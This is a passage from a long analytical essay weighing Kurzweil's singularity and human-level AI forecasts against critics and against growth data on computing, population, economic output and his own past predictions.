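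To illustrate the complexity brake, suppose each further level of understanding takes twice as much research as the last, and the world's capacity for research doubles every two years. Scientists would then gain one level every two years, so exponential growth in effort would produce only steady progress. From 2011 to 2045 they would gain 17 levels. Whether that is enough depends on how many levels human-level AI requires, and Allen and Greaves offered no estimate. AI Impacts makes much the same criticism, arguing that slow progress and a long way to go do not show that researchers will miss a particular date. Allen and Greaves's essay gives good reasons to distrust Kurzweil's timetable but much weaker ones for expecting the singularity to take "a very long time".

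### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book. He expanded the reply in his 2012 book, *How to Create a Mind*.

Allen and Greaves wrote that laws like Kurzweil's "work until they don't". Kurzweil answered that most scientific laws describe the combined result of many unpredictable events. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very accurately. In the same way, he argued, individual research projects are unpredictable but the overall trend is smooth.

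The comparison between research groups and molecules is weaker than it sounds. When many independent events combine, their random variation relative to the total shrinks in proportion to the square root of their number. For 10^22 molecules, the variation is about one part in a hundred billion, but for a hundred research groups it is about 10 per cent. Averaging also removes only independent variation, so if every group is missing the same idea, having more groups will not smooth out the delay.

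On software, Kurzweil cited a calculation by the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, an improvement of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. This shows that software can improve substantially, but Allen and Greaves had asked for programs that do something new, and Grötschel's example is a program that solves the same, fully specified problem faster.

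Kurzweil had a better answer about the complexity of the brain. Allen and Greaves wrote that evolution had refined "every individual structure and neural circuit". Kurzweil replied that such a design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to describe, far more than the genome holds. He concluded that the brain repeats a limited number of patterns many times. In the earlier *One Half an Argument*, published on Edge, he explained that the genome specifies processes that start at random and then organise themselves.

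Kurzweil was right that the genome cannot list every connection in the brain. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) accepts that computer modelling will eventually reverse-engineer the brain, but questions whether the size of the genome shows how complex the brain is. Kurzweil had also used the cerebellum's billions of repeated patterns as evidence of a simple design. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a post on the Al Fin blog, warns against confusing the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, with the far more complex cerebrum.

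Even a simple design would not justify a predicted date. The biologist PZ Myers had already made this objection in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). When Kurzweil protested that he had predicted success within two decades rather than one, Myers replied that the number made no difference, because Kurzweil's only reason for any date was exponential growth.

Kurzweil also attributed his critics' doubts to "scientist's pessimism". He told Honan that specialists are struggling with the next set of problems, so when someone describes the technology ten generations ahead, "their eyes glaze over". Poggio's failed forecast about image-reading software fits this explanation. But specialists also see obstacles that outsiders miss, so we can't tell from Kurzweil's explanation which of their doubts are mistaken. The Al Fin post points out that researchers' past success does not guarantee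 that they will solve all future problems.

### Why the extrapolation worked for the genome

Kurzweil's favourite evidence of scientists' pessimism is the Human Genome Project. Halfway through its fifteen-year schedule, he writes, scientists had read only 1 per cent of the genome, and critics declared the project a failure. At that pace, the project would have taken about 700 years. But the amount of genetic data was doubling every year, and at that rate it takes a little under seven years to get from 1 per cent to 100.

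The arithmetic was right, but the forecast also depended on the cost of reading each letter continuing to fall. If it had stopped falling at the halfway point, the remaining 99 per cent would have taken almost 150 years on the same budget.

Several features of the project made it reasonable to expect otherwise. Scientists already had a method that worked, since Frederick Sanger had published his way of reading DNA in 1977. They could measure their progress by counting how many of the about three billion letters they had read. The cost of each letter was halving every year, as *How to Create a Mind* records, and the last letters were mostly no harder to read than the first. Laboratories could also divide the work among themselves, which is difficult when progress depends on a single idea.

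| | Known method | Countable output | Falling unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | yes | yes, with a known total | yes |
| Human-level AI | partly | yes, but the total is unknown | yes, for a fixed level of performance |
| Brain-computer links | for small groups of neurons | yes | not for surgery |
| Molecular nanotechnology | no | not yet | not yet |

AI most resembles genome sequencing. Training larger networks on more data has repeatedly improved performance, and researchers can measure progress by counting correct answers or by the length of the tasks a system completes. The price of a given level of performance has fallen very quickly. But nobody knows what score corresponds to human-level AI, or whether the present method can reach it.

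When progress is exponential, misjudging the total amount of work changes the finish date relatively little. If the genome had been a thousand times longer, the project would have taken only about ten more years with annual doubling. This is Kurzweil's best defence against the objection that the brain is more complicated than he thinks. It works if the extra difficulty is more of the same work, but not if each further step takes more effort than the last, as Allen and Greaves claimed, or if the method stops working before the end.

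People can extrapolate the speed of brain-computer links from past results. A person could send a computer about 2 bits a minute through such a link in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts expected the links to be as fast as speech by 2020. They were too optimistic, but not absurdly so, since by 2023 experimental implants let paralysed people produce 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation.

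Kurzweil needs much more than fast output, however. His merger requires signals to pass in both directions between computers and a large part of the neocortex. In 2012 he reported that harmless magnetic resonance imaging could show details about a tenth of a millimetre across, but a cube of brain tissue that size contains dozens of neurons. Scanners that could show individual connections destroyed the tissue. His hope of resurrecting his father also rests on the idea that a person is a "mind file", and nobody has yet copied one. There is no known way to collect memories from a living brain, as *Machines of Loving Grace* points out, and faster typing does not help to develop one.

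Molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, fails all three tests. Scientists can move single atoms and fold DNA into simple devices, but nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind, let alone a robot that could navigate the brain's capillaries. There is therefore no output or unit cost to track yet.

The genome project also shows that a successful extrapolation may cover only a small part of what people hope for. It delivered the sequence on time, but not the medicine that was supposed to follow. In *Scientific American*, Horgan cites two *New York Times* journalists who looked at the results after ten years. Nicholas Wade wrote that geneticists were "almost back to square one" in finding the roots of common diseases. Andrew Pollack reported that some experts thought the volume of data might have slowed the drug industry down. Doctors have since gained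 gene therapies and cancer treatments that depend on sequencing, so the 2010 verdict was premature. But the benefits came more slowly than the data, which illustrates Allen and Greaves's distinction between measurement and understanding.

In *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil nevertheless writes that the genome has turned medicine into an information technology, the only kind of technology his law covers. When critics ask why razors have not gone from four blades to eight, he replies that shavers are not yet an information technology. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* suggests that he is cherry-picking and that plenty of technologies have violated his law. The label is reasonable for DNA sequencing, whose product is information, but much less convincing for medicine, whose product is healthier people. If a field counts as an information technology only once it begins to improve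 exponentially, no evidence could ever contradict the law.

### Progress without a theory of the mind

In 2011 Allen and Greaves wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". Kurzweil disputed how hard it would be to gain that understanding, but not that it would be useful. He said Allen had misrepresented him as proposing to simulate a whole brain without knowing how it processes information. Under his proposal, researchers would first learn how each type of neuron works and how the larger modules connect, and then use the brain's methods to speed up AI.

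Developers built large language models by training networks to predict the next word in a text, without first having to explain how people understand language or scan a brain. Brain science contributed the old idea of a network of simple units, but little of the later progress depended on new discoveries about neurons. Of the three routes to human-level AI, building it from scratch has advanced furthest. Allen and Greaves thought this route, too, was unlikely to succeed by 2045.

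Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, came closer to the truth than either side. He argued that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand, so the singularity does not require understanding. He wrongly expected brain scanners to make this possible, but his general point now looks correct. Evolution was always a good precedent, since it produced the human brain without understanding anything.

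Kurzweil still deserves some of the credit. The program that trains a language model is short compared with the finished network, much as he said the genome is short compared with the brain's wiring. He also defended Watson, arguing that it had gained most of its knowledge by reading Wikipedia and other documents. IBM's later attempts to use Watson in medicine largely failed, but learning from ordinary text turned out to be the right idea. But in 2012 Kurzweil himself planned to build a mind from hidden Markov models, a statistical method he had used for speech recognition, and he was unimpressed by the neural networks on which language models depend.

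The complexity brake also remains. Researchers understand trained networks poorly and often cannot explain why a system gives a wrong answer. They can manage without an explanation as long as more computing power and data fix the faults. If some faults persist however large the networks become, researchers may have to understand those faults before they can fix them, and Allen and Greaves's argument would then apply to artificial networks instead of the brain.

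### The obstacles that critics name now

The obstacles have changed since the 2011 exchange. In a 2013 interview with O'Keefe, Kurzweil said that computers were already better at logical thinking but that people still had an edge in emotional intelligence, such as being funny. Critics now worry more about whether AI systems can learn on the job, work reliably and cope with the physical world. Three of the most prominent are Marcus; Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped develop neural networks; and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who publishes dated predictions and scores them every year.

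Continual learning means learning from experience without losing earlier skills. A language model's connections normally stop changing when its developer finishes training it, and later training on new material alone tends to erase some of what it knew. An AI system may therefore repeat a mistake the next day that an employee would have learned to avoid. Developers compensate by letting systems keep notes, giving them very long documents to consult, and releasing retrained models every few months. These remedies preserve facts well but skills less well, because people cannot write down everything that practice teaches them. It is hard to say how serious the problem is. It matters a great deal for replacing an experienced worker, but less for an AI company that can put each month's lessons into its next model.

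Marcus has long argued that language models invent facts and fail on problems unlike those in their training data. He cited a 2025 experiment in which Apple researchers gave AI systems puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The systems solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed as the stack grew. Critics replied that n discs require 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 discs require 32,767, and listing them all would take more text than the systems could produce. The systems could also write a short program to solve the puzzle. The collapse therefore shows less about reasoning than Marcus suggested, though it does show that the systems did not reliably carry out a simple procedure step by step.

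LeCun argues more generally that if a system has the same small chance of error at every step, its chance of finishing without a mistake falls exponentially with the number of steps. With an error rate of 1 per cent, it gets through 100 steps without error only 37 per cent of the time.

The same reasoning shows how misleading a time horizon can be. Suppose a system completes half of its attempts at ten-hour tasks, and its risk of failure is the same in every hour of work.

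| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

An employer who needs 99 per cent reliability would therefore find this system useful only for very short tasks. But if the risk of failure per hour keeps halving each time the time horizon doubles, about six doublings would bring ten-hour tasks up to 99 per cent, which would take about three years at one doubling every six months. The assumption of constant risk is too pessimistic where a system can notice and correct its own errors, as it often can in programming by running the code, though it may be too optimistic where nobody can check the work until much later. Unreliability seems more likely to cause delay than to be a permanent barrier, except perhaps in fields where mistakes are both serious and hard to detect.

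LeCun mainly objects that text is a poor source of knowledge about the world. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal representation that lets it predict the results of its actions and plan. He also thinks predicting words will not produce a good enough one. Language models have weakened this objection by correctly answering many questions about physical situations that critics expected them to get wrong, but conversing well still falls far short of controlling a body.

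Brooks argued in 2025 that humanoid robots will not become dexterous by learning from videos of people, as several companies hope. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and videos do not record what they detect. Language models could learn from decades of text on the internet, but no comparable collection of touch data exists. This is a strong argument about robots, and companies would need to gather that data or find a way to do without it. It matters much less for the software loop, because automated AI research does not require physical dexterity.

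How much these obstacles threaten the forecast of human-level AI therefore depends on the definition. Under Kurzweil's present standard, which requires AI to be an expert in every field at once, the forecast could fail because AI still couldn't do surgery or plumbing long after it had mastered mathematics.

### Whether a forecaster has to know the steps

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, raises a more basic objection. In a 2026 video clip, which Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes at length, she calls the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

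1. The claim relies on recursive self-improvement.
2. Nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build one smarter than people.
3. If anyone could, people would already have built such a machine.
4. The claim is therefore purely speculative, and there is no rational basis for concern about it.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at the same institute, replies that nothing in this argument is specific to AI. Nobody knows all the details of how to build a technology that does not yet exist, so the argument would rule out forecasts of every new technology. It would even rule out forecasts of long-run economic growth, since economists expect most of that growth to come from new and improved technology.

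Häggström's main example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, which nobody yet knew how to build. Häggström argues that, by Hattiangadi's reasoning, Rutherford was right to be dismissive and Roosevelt would have been right to ignore the letter.

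Häggström also finds her conclusion ambiguous. She may mean that the probability of such AI by 2030 is negligible, or that people should ignore the possibility whatever its probability. The argument supports neither, because not knowing the method is a reason for uncertainty, and someone who is uncertain should not set the probability close to zero. He adds that people usually learn about a technology by trial and error, which may not be possible if the first failure is catastrophic.

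His reply succeeds against the argument as Hattiangadi states it. The history of neural networks also contradicts her third premise, because people can know how to do something and still lack the means. Rosenblatt, for example, had the right idea decades before anyone had the computing power to make it work. Her second premise is true but matters less than she thinks. Engineers built the first large language models without being able to specify the operations by which those models would translate or write programs.

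A more modest version of her objection holds, because she was criticising the claim that smarter machines are *likely* by 2030, which needs more support than the claim that they are possible. In the nuclear example, Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction in 1933 but did not know which element would sustain one, so he had reason to take the possibility seriously but no basis for naming a year. By the time of the 1939 letter, physicists had split uranium and found that it released the neutrons a chain reaction needs, so it was reasonable to forecast a bomb within several years.

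Häggström recommends the work of Chan and colleagues and of Forethought as a better approach to the question, and says it would be unjust to call such work purely speculative. These researchers are further along than Szilard was in 1933, because they have modeled the loop and estimated its parameters from data. They do not yet have the equivalent of the uranium experiments, since estimates of r still fall on both sides of the threshold.

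## Whether the growth trends can last as long as the forecast needs

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula under which world population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. This is a literal singularity forecast, and it even has a margin of error. The population is actually about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*), so the forecast failed well before its date. But the formula fitted almost two thousand years of data and then did well for another three decades, so its failure is a warning to anyone who extends a growth curve to 2045.

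### A hyperbola fitted to world population

In most models of animal populations, crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can solve more of its problems. They assumed that the percentage growth rate rises with the population N, in proportion to N^(1/k) for some constant k. This gives dN/dt = a·N^(1+1/k), where a is another constant, and the solution is a hyperbola. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

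N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error was about 7 per cent, and they gave the date of infinity a margin of five and a half years. Because k is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost proportional to the population, which is the relationship that Kremer later derived from the spread of inventions.

The table compares the formula with the World Bank's *Population, Total for World* and the World Bank's *Population Growth for World*.

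| Year | Population by formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate by formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.5% | 1.4% (1961) |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.68 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.44 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.30 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.16 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.85 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

For more than thirty years, there were more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's bibliography lists his 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* says population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the end of this period at about 1993 and says the equation had done better than most experts until then.

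The slowdown was visible much earlier in the growth rate, which peaked in 1963, three years after the paper appeared, and was below the rate the formula required from 1975. Population stayed ahead of the formula for almost two more decades only because it had grown so fast in the 1960s. The growth rate is therefore a better check on a forecast of accelerating growth than the total, which can stay on schedule long after the acceleration has stopped.

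The demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow, ended the acceleration. Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023) reports that the population grew by only about 0.04 per cent a year before 1700, because so many children died. Growth rose as health improved and fell again as people chose to have fewer children. The United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion towards the end of this century. Neither famine nor lack of space caused the slowdown. People went on feeding themselves, as von Foerster expected, but he wrongly assumed that a more capable humanity would use its advantages to have more children.

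He may not have meant the forecast literally. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe the population would become infinite and was using the equation to get attention. He and his students wanted governments to halve the birth rate, and it has since fallen by slightly more than half. As a warning, the paper described a danger that people avoided. But its authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusion when demographers and mathematicians called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Textbooks cited the equation into the 1980s, usually at face value.

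The forecast also passes the test that Kelly used an imaginary Benjamin Franklin to set for Kurzweil's milestone chart, because its predicted date does not move along with the forecaster. Von Foerster and his students calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The forecast had a long data series, a close fit and a plausible cause, but it failed because, within a few years, greater prosperity no longer led to more children. According to Our World in Data, demographers expected the slowdown because they had seen growth slow in one country after another, which taught them something about the mechanism that they could not have learned from the world total.

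### Kurzweil's curve for computing

Kurzweil also considered a hyperbola and rejected it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he shows that knowledge W would become infinite at a finite date if it grew at the rate dW/dt = W². He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and thought the data matched double exponential growth instead. He suggested that networks might explain the growth beyond a simple exponential. If each user gains from a network in proportion to the logarithm of its size, the equation for W includes a W·ln W term, and its solution is a double exponential.

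The curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines gives S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ S = 6 × (20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The slope of this curve implies a doubling time of about 27 months in 1950, 14 in 2005, 11 in 2023 and 8 in 2045. Even with this acceleration, the curve doesn't reach 10^26 calculations per second, his figure for all human brains, until about 2049. Getting there by 2045 from roughly 10^10 in 2005 would take 53 doublings in 40 years, or one every nine months.

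The actual doubling time has been longer than the 14 months that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2005, and it has hardly changed. It averaged about 16 months between his 2005 and 2024 books, and his figure of a 2.8-billion-fold increase from 1969 to 2016 implies a doubling every 18 months. Growth may have accelerated slightly between the two periods, but they overlap, and choosing different machines could produce a difference of that size.

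The twentieth-century data probably appeared to accelerate because they combined a slow period with a fast one. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus found a major break around the Second World War. Progress was slow in the age of mechanical calculators and fast once computers were electronic. A single curve drawn through both periods has to bend upwards, even if growth was steady within each. If one change of technology caused the bend, there is no reason to expect the curve to keep bending. Kurzweil's 2024 chart begins in 1939, so it leaves out most of the slow period, which may be why its line is straight.

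Measurements of individual chips show slower progress still. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, released between 2006 and 2021. The number of calculations per second that a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years, or about every two years for the chips that AI researchers used. A later Epoch AI analysis found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by about 30 per cent a year, which also means a doubling roughly every two years.

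Part of the difference comes from what counts as a calculation. Epoch AI compares chips at the same numerical precision, whereas Kurzweil plots the best price-performance achieved in each year. AI chips improved about tenfold when designers added circuits for less precise arithmetic, which neural networks tolerate well. This was a real gain for AI, but designers can't repeat it many times, because a number needs at least one bit. A doubling time of sixteen months may therefore be too optimistic for the next twenty years.

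In about 2024, $1,000 bought 1.35 × 10^14 calculations per second. The next table starts from that figure and shows when $1,000 would buy each of the two amounts of computing that Kurzweil has associated with 2045.

| Doubling time | A million brains at his 2024 estimate (10^20) | All human brains at his 2005 estimate (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2039 | 2054 |
| 16 months | 2050 | 2077 |
| 2 years | 2063 | 2103 |
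| 2½ years | 2073 | 2123 |

Even doubling every nine months from now on would not reach the larger amount by 2045, because growth has fallen behind since 2005. Reaching it by then would require doubling about every six and a half months.

Buyers could make up part of the shortfall by spending more. In Kurzweil's calculation, as AI Impacts reconstructs it, the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing in the mid-2040s. World output is a little over a hundred times that, so spending all of it on computers would add just under seven doublings, or about nine years of progress at the sixteen-month rate. Rising budgets can therefore speed up AI considerably for a few years, as they have recently, but they cannot substitute for falling prices over decades.

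### Modis and the case for S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, thinks that series like these are the early parts of logistic curves. His main evidence is a list of milestones like the one Kurzweil used. Kurzweil took some of his data from Modis, who had combined more than a dozen lists of turning points in the history of the universe, life and technology into 28 milestones.

To measure change from the milestones, Modis assumed that they were all equally important. He defined a milestone's importance as the amount of change it brought multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone therefore brought twice as much change if the next one came after 50 years rather than 100. He then fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to the results. In the logistic fit, change is now at about its fastest, and the gaps between milestones will soon grow. This fit predicts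 the next two milestones in about 2033 and 2078.

Modis checked the fit in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022). By his calculation, the exponential would have produced five new milestones since his original study, and he had seen none. Kurzweil's reading of the chart does badly on this test. But Modis himself decided what counted as a milestone, and someone else might include the smartphone or the large language model. Historians also need time to agree on which recent events mattered, so any list will seem to slow down near its end. The loss of old records makes milestones cluster near the present, which distorts his logistic as much as the exponential.

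His record with S-curves on firmer data is mixed at best. In *Predictions* (1992), he expected AIDS deaths in the United States to level off at a little over 2 per cent of all deaths. They peaked at about that share in the mid-1990s, but new drugs then caused a steep fall that a levelling curve does not predict. Other forecasters have done worse with the same method. In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the population of the United States and got a ceiling of 197 million, which the country passed in the 1960s. In 1936 Pearl and Sophia Gould put the ceiling for the world at about 2.6 billion, but by 1960 the population was already 3.02 billion.

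Both hyperbolic and logistic forecasts of world population have thus failed, the first because growth slowed and the second because it did not slow soon enough. Early data reveal almost nothing about a logistic curve's ceiling, because when a quantity is at a tenth of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate has fallen by only a tenth. A decline that small would be very hard to detect in a series as noisy as the price of computing.

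The same arithmetic weakens Kurzweil's case. If the price-performance of computing followed a simple logistic curve, eight decades of steady exponential growth would show only that the ceiling was at least about ten times higher than today's level. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which would take less than four and a half years at one doubling every sixteen months. The steady growth so far is therefore no assurance that the trend will last until 2045. The only assurance comes from reasons to expect no nearby ceiling, such as the very high physical limits on computation and engineers' past success in replacing one kind of hardware with another. Modis's general rule that natural growth follows S-curves is probably right, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is or when growth will slow.

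### Nordhaus's tests of an economic singularity

Nordhaus, a Nobel-winning economist, asks in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (circulated in 2015, published in 2021) how economic statistics would change before a singularity. He defines a singularity as a point after which rapid progress in computing makes the growth of the whole economy accelerate sharply.

Fast progress in one industry cannot make the whole economy grow very fast while that industry remains small. If an input earns a share s of national income and grows by g per cent a year, it adds about s × g to economic growth. For example, if computing equipment earns 4 per cent of income and grows by 50 per cent a year, it adds two percentage points. To add twenty points at the same growth rate, it would have to earn 40 per cent of income. The main question is therefore whether computing's share of income rises as computing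 gets cheaper.

Computing's share of the economy can grow through consumers or producers. Consumers may spend a larger part of their budgets on digital goods as prices fall, which is the subject of Quiggin's argument about the elasticity of demand. For producers, the elasticity of substitution measures how readily they replace workers and ordinary equipment with computers when computers become relatively cheaper. If it is above one, the share of income that goes to computers rises, and in the long run almost everything depends on them. If it is below one, labour and other scarce inputs take a growing share and hold growth back.

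Nordhaus tested both possibilities, mostly on American data from after the Second World War.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Goods whose relative prices fall take a larger share of consumer spending | In general, they do not |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It does not |
| The stock of capital grows faster than output | It does not |
| Capital earns a larger share of national income | It does, slowly |
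| Computing and software make up more of the capital stock | They do, slowly |

He then projected the two favourable trends forward and found that they would take about a century to reach the levels associated with a singularity, which would put it after 2100. He concluded that the singularity is not near.

These tests are the best in this debate, because they use published statistics and could have come out the other way. They also look for changes that should appear before the explosion, much as the growth rate of population turned before the total did. But a rising capital share can also come from higher rents or companies with more market power, so even the favourable results are ambiguous. Nordhaus's data also end before companies began to use large language models. He measured how well computers had replaced workers when people still had to write down every step of a task for the computer.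 If AI can do most intellectual work, the elasticity may be higher in future than in any of his data, and his estimate of a century would then be far too long. His results are strong evidence against the claim that the economy was already accelerating towards a singularity, but much weaker evidence against the claim that human-level AI would start one.

### Roodman's model of world output

The best evidence for acceleration comes from a much longer period. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for Open Philanthropy, fits a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. As in von Foerster's formula, the growth rate depends on the current total. Roodman added random shocks whose effects carry over into later years, so his model produces a range of possible futures instead of one curve. In half of them, output becomes infinite by 2047.

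Roodman does not believe that output can become infinite. He takes the model's prediction that it will as a sign that the model leaves something out, and suggests natural resources. When he adds a stock of resources that production can use up, the economy may collapse instead of exploding. He thinks the long record suggests instability more than it suggests any date. He also checked how well the model would have predicted each observation from the earlier ones. Growth was faster than the model predicted during the Industrial Revolution and slower in recent decades.

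The slowdown is the main problem for the forecast. World output grew by more than 5 per cent a year on average in the 1960s and by about 3 per cent in the 2010s. Hyperbolic growth requires the rate to rise, so the predicted date has moved later. Von Foerster's fit to population gave 2026. In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted similar curves to population, output and financial indices and got 2052, give or take ten years. The dates are not strictly comparable because the studies use different data and methods, but the date would not have moved later if growth had stayed on a hyperbola. The closeness of Roodman's 2047 to Kurzweil's 2045 is no reason for more confidence in either. Roodman's model predicts faster growth than the world now has, and Kurzweil's date comes from a computing trend that did not accelerate as required.

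The early data are also poor. Nobody measured output for most of history, so historians estimate it by multiplying a rough population figure by an assumed income per person close to subsistence. Roodman's series for those millennia is therefore mostly a population series, and it shows much the same pattern von Foerster found. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), argues that these figures are too unreliable to show steady acceleration, and that they fit just as well with thousands of years of slow growth followed by one large jump around the Industrial Revolution.

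The economist Robin Hanson had already described history in roughly that way. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides it into periods of steady exponential growth with abrupt changes between them. The human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every fifteen years in the industrial period. If another such change came, the economy might double in weeks.

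Hanson's account gives a good reason not to assume that growth will stay as steady as it has been for the past fifty years. An economist in 1700 could have pointed to a far longer record of steady growth, yet growth later sped up. Our World in Data puts population growth before 1700 at 0.04 per cent a year, a rate at which population takes more than 1,700 years to double. At the 1963 peak rate, doubling took about 33 years. But Hanson has only two changes of speed to work from. They justify little more than taking the possibility of a third seriously, and they cannot show when it will come or how large it will be.

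A forecast that dates the singularity needs a cause for the accelerating growth, and the most plausible candidate is a feedback loop between people and inventions that broke in the 1960s. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that slower population growth broke this loop and so cancelled the singularity von Foerster had predicted. The Industrial Revolution replaced some labour with machines, but research still required people, and rich countries were slow to turn their wealth into new researchers. AI might restore the loop by letting companies turn money directly into researchers. The shift to smaller families that slowed population growth would not limit the number of AI researchers. But restoring the loop would bring back the acceleration only if the returns to research effort are high enough.

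### Which trends support which forecast

Of these series, only the price-performance of computing supports continued exponential growth at a rate useful to Kurzweil's forecast. It is strong evidence that the next few doublings will happen, and so that the hardware needed for human-level AI will be available by 2029. Projections for 2045 vary widely. $1,000 would buy about 7 × 10^18 calculations per second if price-performance keeps doubling every sixteen months, but only about 5 × 10^16 if the doubling time lengthens to the two and a half years that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured.

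Data on world population and output support acceleration only up to about the 1960s. Since then, the population growth rate has fallen by more than half, and output has grown more slowly too. Nordhaus's measurements of American productivity show no acceleration. The lists of milestones can't support an exponential or a logistic curve unless someone other than the forecaster decides what counts as a milestone.

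Extending any of these curves on its current path therefore does not produce a singularity by 2045. Anyone who forecasts one by then has to assume that growth will speed up, and the evidence for that would have to come from AI itself.

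## How earlier predictions turned out

Kurzweil says that 86 per cent of his predictions have come true, but independent graders have put the figure between 7 and 42 per cent. His admirers often cite the higher number, which might persuade someone who is not convinced by the growth curves. People who predicted that AI would not manage some task also made some bad mistakes.

### Where the 86 per cent comes from

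In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded the 147 predictions for 2009 that he counted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent of the total. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. He thought this fair because the book gave its predictions by decade, and because his critics had said he was wrong by decades or centuries.

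The score covered one book's predictions for one target year, but people later repeated it as if it covered Kurzweil's whole career. The engineer Dan Luu, in *futurist predictions*, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who wrote that Kurzweil had made 147 predictions "since the 1990's".

Much of the 86 per cent depends on how Kurzweil reads his own words. He marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting music players and cameras as portable computers. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he marked this essentially correct after including the printer on a person's desk to get close to a dozen. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* makes the same complaint about a 2005 talk in which he said that "by 2010 computers will disappear".

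Some of Kurzweil's defences of his predictions are fair. A critic had marked as false his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye, but Kurzweil had not said they would be common, and a few companies did make them. He was too generous to himself about telephones that translate speech. He had predicted that people would commonly use them by 2009, but in his defence he pointed to apps that went on sale late that year. The economist Arnold Kling (2017), in *Reality vs. Kurzweil’s expectations*, thought the technology was only then beginning to emerge.

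His allowance for lateness also hides large errors, and the faster a field grows, the larger the error a few years can cover. He had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 million billion calculations per second by 2009. IBM planned to start up such a machine in 2012, so he said he was off by a few years. A critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", since the fastest computer in late 2010 was still nearly eight times slower. Both descriptions are accurate, because a factor of eight is only three doublings, which supercomputers can achieve in a few years.

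### Independent graders

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the same book's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports that nine volunteers judged 42 per cent of the predictions true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through the website Youtopia, graded more harshly.

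| Grader | Predictions graded | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2%, with 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | a list on Wikipedia | 7% | not stated |

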